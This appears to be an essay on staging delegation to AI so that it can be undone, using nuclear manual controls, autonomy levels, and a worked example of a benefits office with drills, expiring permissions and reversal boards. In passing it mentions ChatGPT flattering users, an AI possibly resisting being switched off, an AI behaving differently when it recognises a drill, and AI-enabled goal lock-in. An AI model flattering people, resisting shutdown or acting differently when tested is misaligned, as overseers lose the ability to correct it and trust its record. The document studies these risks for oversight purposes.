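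AI has progressed quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In early 2025, AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, according to Anthropic. A year later, they could complete 12-hour tasks. That alone doesn't refute an argument about adoption, but adoption was also fast at Anthropic, where Claude's share of the code rose from a few per cent to over 90 per cent in about 19 months. Anthropic is an extreme case, because its staff build the product, no regulator has to approve their code, and they can correct most mistakes easily. A hospital has none of these advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable therefore looks too slow for software companies but may still be right for surgery.

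Even where adoption is slow, people may not be able to reverse it. Exchanges moved to computers over decades and still can't go back to their trading floors. Slow change gives institutions time to respond, but skills can fade unnoticed in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutions has more support, because courts, regulators and voters reversed several of the earlier decisions, including some that had stood for years.

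The two sides disagree most about whether a firm that keeps people in control can survive. Suppose human oversight costs 5 per cent of a firm's revenue and prevents failures that would cost 8 per cent. The careful firm does better than its careless rivals, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if outsiders bear three-quarters of the cost of those failures, oversight saves the firm only 2 per cent, and the careless rivals do better, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Laws that make firms pay for the harm they cause would restore the careful firm's advantage, so which side is right depends partly on choices that governments haven't made yet.

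### Copies and rollbacks

Software is easier to restore than any machine in the earlier cases. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A company that keeps the old weights can restore last year's model without finding retired workers or spare parts, although it needs suitable computers to run it.

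AI companies already restore earlier versions of their models. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. A company can also give two versions the same tasks and compare the results before it relies on the new one, whereas the New York Stock Exchange could not have run the same morning's trading both with and without floor traders.

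The ability to roll back to an earlier AI model is the best reason to think that delegation to AI could be easier to reverse than earlier automation. But a rollback doesn't bring back the people who did the work before AI. It fixes the problem if the fault is new. If every version has the fault, or if delegating the task was itself the mistake, the organisation still needs a manual fallback.

A rollback also can't undo what the system has already done, such as sending money or publishing someone's medical records. And the old version may not be capable enough for the work now expected of it. If a firm has spent a year building its procedures around a model that can work unaided for 12 hours, an older model that can work for only an hour and a half won't be able to run them.

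A decision can also be irreversible because AI models are easy to copy. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall those copies the way a carmaker can ask owners to bring their cars back.

People have less time to use any of these remedies when a system improves quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Recursive self-improvement means AI that designs its own successor, which then does the same. If each version helps to build the next, a fault in one may pass to its successors. Engineers would then have to return to the last version without the fault, which they could do only if they knew which version that was.

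### Lock-in that somebody wants

In most of the earlier cases, people became locked in without intending to, and few would have objected if someone had made it easier to switch back. AI might also let a government or company lock in its own goals on purpose.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by advanced AI could feasibly pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if no rival was strong enough to stop it. The paper does not argue that this is likely. Regimes now change partly because leaders die and their successors want something else. An AI system able to do nearly all the work of a government wouldn't have to age, and its owners could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and correct any that changed.

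An institution with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each century would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. To have even a 37 per cent chance, it would have to cut the risk to one in 10,000 per century. Finnveden and his co-authors think error correction and overwhelming power could make an institution that stable, but nobody has any experience of one.

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses other ways events this century could have very long-lasting effects, such as rulers living far longer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues studied a milder form of lock-in, in which AI models learn opinions from people and then teach them back, so that beliefs become harder to change. They found lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' conversations after OpenAI released new models, though changes in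 who was using the models, or what for, might explain some of that.

Deliberate lock-in differs from the six thresholds because the people who impose it would try to keep rebuild time long. The Navy's admirals wanted to bring back physical throttles, and the Dutch government was willing to return to pencil-and-paper voting. But a regime that had automated its police and civil service would have a strong reason to stop anyone from learning to run them manually.

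## How can delegation to advanced AI be staged so that it can be undone?

An organisation that wants to be able to take work back from an AI system has to arrange this while people can still do the work. Staged delegation means handing over tasks or decisions in steps, each conditional on evidence from the one before. Steps alone don't keep a way back, since stock exchanges also moved to computers in stages. The organisation also has to guard against the six changes that made earlier handovers hard to undo:

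| Part of a staged handover | Change it guards against |
|---|---|
| Running the old method beside the new one | People scrap the old equipment |
| A reserve of practised staff | The last skilled people leave |
| A measured condition for each step | Essential work outgrows what people can do by hand |
| Regular drills without the system | The surroundings adapt to the automation unnoticed |
| Permissions that expire unless renewed | A temporary permission becomes permanent |
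| A named body able to reverse a step | Someone else holds the power to reverse it |

### Manual controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a useful precedent because US regulators have required a manual fallback for its digital safety systems since 1993. A plant's protection system shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling when instruments detect a dangerous change. Engineers install several copies so that the plant stays safe if one fails, but copies that run the same software can share a fault. If each of four units fails one time in 1,000 when needed, and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in a trillion. If the units share a bug that some condition triggers one time in 100,000, all four fail together ten million times as often.

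Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It was less of a concern with older analogue equipment, which used no software and combined fewer functions, according to *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a staff paper for the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Plant owners can't rule it out by testing. All but a few simple digital systems are too complex to test fully, according to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers.

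The 1993 policy therefore called for displays and manual controls in the main control room that a fault in the digital system is unlikely to disable. Operators must be able to use them to control the nuclear reaction, cool the core, keep enough coolant in the reactor, and seal the containment building and keep it intact. The NRC gives the example of connecting the controls downstream of any equipment that the shared fault could affect, because an operator's command might otherwise pass through the broken computer. Reviewers also check that operators have written procedures and training, and that they could realistically carry out the actions in an emergency.

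In May 2023 the commissioners relaxed the policy that required plants to have a different kind of backup wherever a shared fault could disable a safety function. Plants may now do without one if they show that other measures deal with the fault or that it would add very little risk. Nobody has enough experience to estimate how often such faults occur, so analysts can assume that one happens. They then check, among other things, that the yearly chance of core damage rises by less than one in a million.

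The manual controls caused more disagreement. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wanted regulators to weigh these against risk too. Dorman advised against it because operators without independent controls couldn't perform the critical safety functions by hand after a shared fault. The commissioners then went further than their staff had proposed, and NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* lets an applicant propose "a different approach" if the plant's design is comparably safe.

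This is a modest change in practice. Reviewers will generally still expect the applicant to show that manual actions work, that operators have practised them and that the equipment isn't vulnerable to the same fault. The new wording may mostly help reactor designs that have no conventional control room. But owners can now argue, plant by plant, for leaving out controls that the policy used to require of everyone.

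Organisations that use AI also find shared faults hard to estimate, because every copy of a model may make the same mistake. They can use the NRC's method of assuming that such a fault will happen and asking whether people could cope.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five steps by the role that remains for the user:

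| Level | User's role | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Direct all the work, with the agent helping on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work and take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Give advice, pause the agent and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Approve or reject important actions, and help when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watch, and press an emergency off switch |

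*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which ranks the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, has adopted these levels. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level separately from its abilities. A company could therefore move a capable agent from level 4 back to level 2 without replacing it, as long as the company still had people to do the extra work.

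The step from level 2 to level 3 weakens a manual fallback the most. A level 3 agent may not let the user take over its work directly, although the user can still correct or stop it. Unless the organisation keeps another way to do the job, it can lose its fallback two levels before the agent becomes fully autonomous.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. Renewal after each change suits AI better than a fixed yearly review, since a supplier may update its model many times a year.

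*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, so people can't tell from an agent's level whether they can undo what it does. If an agent permanently deletes a record, the record is gone even if a person approved the deletion.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would therefore give agents standing permission only for routine tasks that people can easily reverse. For high-stakes work, permission would last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. The system would automatically cancel an agent's permissions if the agent's record suddenly worsened or a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a way to build this with a digital credential that ties an agent to its human owner. The credential has a start and end time,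 and the owner can revoke it early.

Automatic expiry of an AI agent's permission causes trouble if nobody can take over the work. If the permission lapses at midnight and 10,000 people apply for something the next morning, somebody still has to decide their cases. The permission should fall back to the previous step in the delegation, and people have to keep that step working.

### An office that decides 10,000 cases a day

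Suppose a public office has 500 caseworkers who each decide 20 housing benefit applications every working day, or 10,000 in total. The office wants AI to take over most of the work, leaving 100 caseworkers who together could decide 2,000 applications a day by hand.

#### Choosing the urgent cases

If the AI system fails after the handover, the office can't decide 8,000 of the day's cases, so it needs to know in advance which ones can wait. Suppose 600 applicants a day face eviction or have no money for food and need an answer that day. Another 900 can wait a week, and 8,500 can wait 30 working days. Staff can decide all 1,500 urgent cases and 500 of the rest. The other 8,000 join a queue each day, and the first of them reach their deadline after about six weeks. The 100 caseworkers therefore give the office that long, rather than one day, to repair the system, switch to another supplier or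 hire help.

The AI system shouldn't be the only thing that sorts the cases, because its list might be unavailable in an outage. Sorting 10,000 applications by hand on the day, at one minute each, would take 167 hours, more than a fifth of the time that 100 people have in a 7.5-hour day. They could then decide only about 1,560 cases, barely enough to cover the urgent ones. It takes less staff time to ask applicants on the form about eviction dates and money for food, and have ordinary software keep a separate list of the answers.

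#### Keeping staff in practice

On a normal day the office gives 500 cases to its caseworkers, who decide them from start to finish without seeing the AI's answer. Each caseworker gets five, which take a quarter of their time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this sort of deliberate inefficiency as a way to preserve skills. Deciding cases this way also keeps the old forms and software in use.

Half of the 500 should be urgent cases, since staff would mostly face those in an outage. The office should pick cases at random within each group. If staff saw only cases that were difficult for the AI, they would get out of practice with ordinary ones. Trainees need a different mix, and Tomašev and colleagues propose giving them tasks at the edge of their ability while gradually withdrawing the AI's help.

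The AI also decides these 500 cases in the background, so the office can compare the two sets of answers every day. Both sets can agree and still be wrong, so the office needs a stricter test before it hands over more work.

#### A condition for each step

The office first records the AI's answers without using them. It then lets the AI decide 1,000 cases a day, then 4,000 and finally 9,500. Before each increase, experienced staff decide 2,000 randomly chosen cases again and compare their decisions with the AI's. The increase goes ahead only if they find 29 or fewer serious mistakes by the AI. If caseworkers make a serious mistake in 2 per cent of cases, an AI that made as many would pass about 4 per cent of the time, and one that made half as many would pass about 98 per cent of the time. Each test takes as much labour as 100 caseworkers provide in a day.

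The office can easily reduce the AI's share while the staff are still there. If it raises the share to 4,000 cases on Monday and finds a problem on Wednesday, its 500 caseworkers can take the cases back on Thursday. The office needs only 300 caseworkers at that step, but once the other 200 have gone, hiring and training replacements would take months. Letting people go should therefore be a separate step with its own condition, such as six months without a serious problem and a successful drill with the smaller staff. If a caseworker costs $60,000 a year, keeping 200 of them for six extra months costs $6 million, though the office could recover some of that by having them clear old cases.

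Delaying the effect of the AI's decisions can also make them easier to undo. If refusals take effect after five days, staff have time to correct a faulty batch before anyone loses a home.

#### The drill

Four times a year, the office switches the AI off for a day without telling staff the date beforehand. It also switches off other tools that use the same model, such as one that summarises documents. By closing time, caseworkers must decide all 1,500 urgent cases and enter the decisions in the payment system without going through the AI, much as a nuclear operator's controls bypass the digital system. Routine cases wait until the next day.

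Once a year the drill should last a week, because people who can work at full speed for a day may not be able to keep it up. The week-long drill leaves 40,000 routine cases in the queue. If the AI can handle 5,000 more cases a day than usual, it will clear them in eight working days.

Drills can reveal unplanned changes. For example, applicants' documents may now arrive in a format that only the AI can read, or the payment system may no longer accept decisions typed by a person. A drill also tests whether the AI system lets people switch it off, which the off-switch game suggests designers can't take for granted. But a system that recognises a drill might behave differently in a real emergency.

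Suppose staff decide only 1,320 urgent cases in a one-day drill. Managers switch the AI back on in the late afternoon so that the other 180 applicants get an answer. The office then postpones the next step and any staff cuts, gives caseworkers more practice and repeats the drill a month later. It should do the same if staff decide enough cases but make too many serious mistakes.

It should also stop if urgent cases rise above 1,800 a day, which is 90 per cent of what staff can handle. If urgent cases grew by 10 per cent a year, they would pass that limit in two years. The office would then have to train more people before giving the AI more work, even if the AI had made no mistakes.

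#### Renewing the permission

Permission for each step lasts a year, or until the supplier makes a significant change to the model. If nobody renews it, the AI's share falls back to the previous step. US regulators similarly plan to widen Zoox's permissions one authorisation at a time.

An expiry date can become a formality. Georgia's legislature postponed its deadline for replacing the state's voting system because no replacement was ready. The office will have the same problem if it lets the AI decide 9,500 cases and cuts its staff to 100. Going back to the previous step would take 300 caseworkers, so whoever reviews the permission will feel obliged to renew it. From then on, the office's only fallback will be to decide urgent cases by hand while it looks for another system. The review before the last staff cut is therefore the most important one.

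### Oversight that exists only on paper

In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and often accept an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice. The policies can then make matters worse by making a flawed system look safe and letting officials blame the person assigned to supervise it. Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern about experts included mainly to absorb blame.

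The office could easily make this mistake by asking staff to approve every AI decision. Staff spend a quarter of their time on practice cases, which leaves the equivalent of 75 full-time caseworkers. They would have about three and a half minutes for each of the AI's 9,500 cases, but deciding a case properly takes more than 22 minutes. They would learn more by deciding 1,500 of those cases again from the beginning.

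Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making approval harder, for example by asking for written reasons, but only in uncertain or important cases, because people who get constant requests stop reading them. The office can measure the problem by adding 100 cases with known mistakes to the approvers' work. If the approvers catch 40, human approval catches about 40 per cent of such mistakes.

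Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. Drills and planted mistakes provide such evidence if someone outside the office picks the dates and cases. He also wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision at all, which even a well-run drill can't do.

#### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

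These rules cover stopping and correcting a system much better than they cover replacing it. A benefits office could satisfy Article 14 with a good stop button and a few well-trained supervisors and still have nobody to decide the next day's 10,000 cases.

The rules also don't apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties the European Commission proposed to postpone. For uses such as benefits, the duties on high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a start date of August 2028. An office that began its handover now could lay off most of its caseworkers before Article 14 took effect.

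### Who can order a reversal?

The office needs a board that can return the AI to an earlier stage of delegation and that doesn't report to the managers who bought the system. The board should choose the drill dates and see the results directly. The supplier's contract should let the office reduce the AI's share of the work without the supplier's consent, keep using the previous version of the model for a fixed period, and take its case records elsewhere.

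Members of the US Congress have proposed giving the federal government power over AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

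None of the three main AI bills had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Schiff had also called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

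The proposals differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under Schiff's bill, a company would have to keep its model off the market until the government approved it. According to The Next Web's October report, a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let a company release its model unless the government convinced a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Requiring approval first is closer to a permission that expires, because a delay leaves the earlier arrangement in place. But an understaffed regulator could hold back useful models for months.

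These proposals mainly concern the companies that develop AI. Like the kill functions on stock exchanges, a government shutdown would stop a system without taking over its work. If 3,000 benefits offices used one model and none could manage without it, ministers or regulators would hesitate to switch it off even with good evidence against it. Requiring essential services to keep a fallback would therefore make a shutdown power easier to use.

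#### When people misuse the override

A manager could declare an emergency, switch off the AI and decide applications by hand to favour friends or punish opponents. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that someone might damage a competitor's agent by falsely reporting failures.

The office can limit such abuse by requiring two people to order a switch to manual work and by ending manual work after five days unless the board extends it. Auditors should recheck decisions made by hand as often as they recheck the AI's. These limits shouldn't apply to an emergency stop, which one person must be able to order at once.

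This would probably catch a dishonest manager, but not a government that controlled the board and the auditors. Having many people do the work may help in that case, because some of them can refuse or report an unlawful order. Citizens would lose this protection in the kind of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But officials have often carried out unjust orders, so keeping people in the office doesn't guarantee fair decisions.

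### Cost, competition and trust

If the office would need 40 people for appeals and checks even without a fallback, the other 60 cost $3.6 million a year, or $1.44 a case over 250 working days. A public office can ask its government for that money, but a private insurer might lose customers to rivals that don't keep a reserve. Staging the handover doesn't solve this problem. Tomašev and colleagues propose mandatory checks, called safety floors, for work such as payments and health data. A regulator could require a reserve in the same way, but it couldn't bind competitors in other countries.

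The reserve might not be worth its cost even without competitors. If the AI fails for five days once every ten years, the office spends $36 million to protect 7,500 urgent cases, or $4,800 for each. Sending every urgent applicant $500 until the system was working again would cost $3.75 million, and is probably the better fallback for a short outage. The payments wouldn't help if the AI had been deciding cases badly for a year, because the office would need people who could recognise the mistakes and decide the cases properly.

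Some would argue that the office should eventually hand over the work for good, as building owners did with lifts. Feng and colleagues accept that human involvement can make results worse when the information is too complex for people to follow. How much evidence the office needs before a permanent handover depends on the kind of failure. With 2.5 million cases a year, it can soon measure how often the AI makes ordinary mistakes. It learns much more slowly about rare failures that affect every case at once. If such failures happened three times a decade on average, a decade would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing without one. Each major change to the model also makes the earlier record less informative.

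*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that people trust human officials partly because officials face consequences for misusing authority. An AI system doesn't face consequences in the same way, so the paper recommends limiting what the system can do without review. This is a good reason not to treat an AI's record like an employee's, though a long record in the right conditions is still evidence. The office should choose those conditions because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, an agent that picks its own tasks can build a good reputation on easy ones.

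A staged handover can become a lasting one, but the board still has to judge how much risk applicants should bear. If the AI passes its tests for years, the board could cut the reserve from 100 caseworkers to 50 and run the drills again. Fifty people could still decide the 600 cases that can't wait a day, and they could train others if the board changed its mind.
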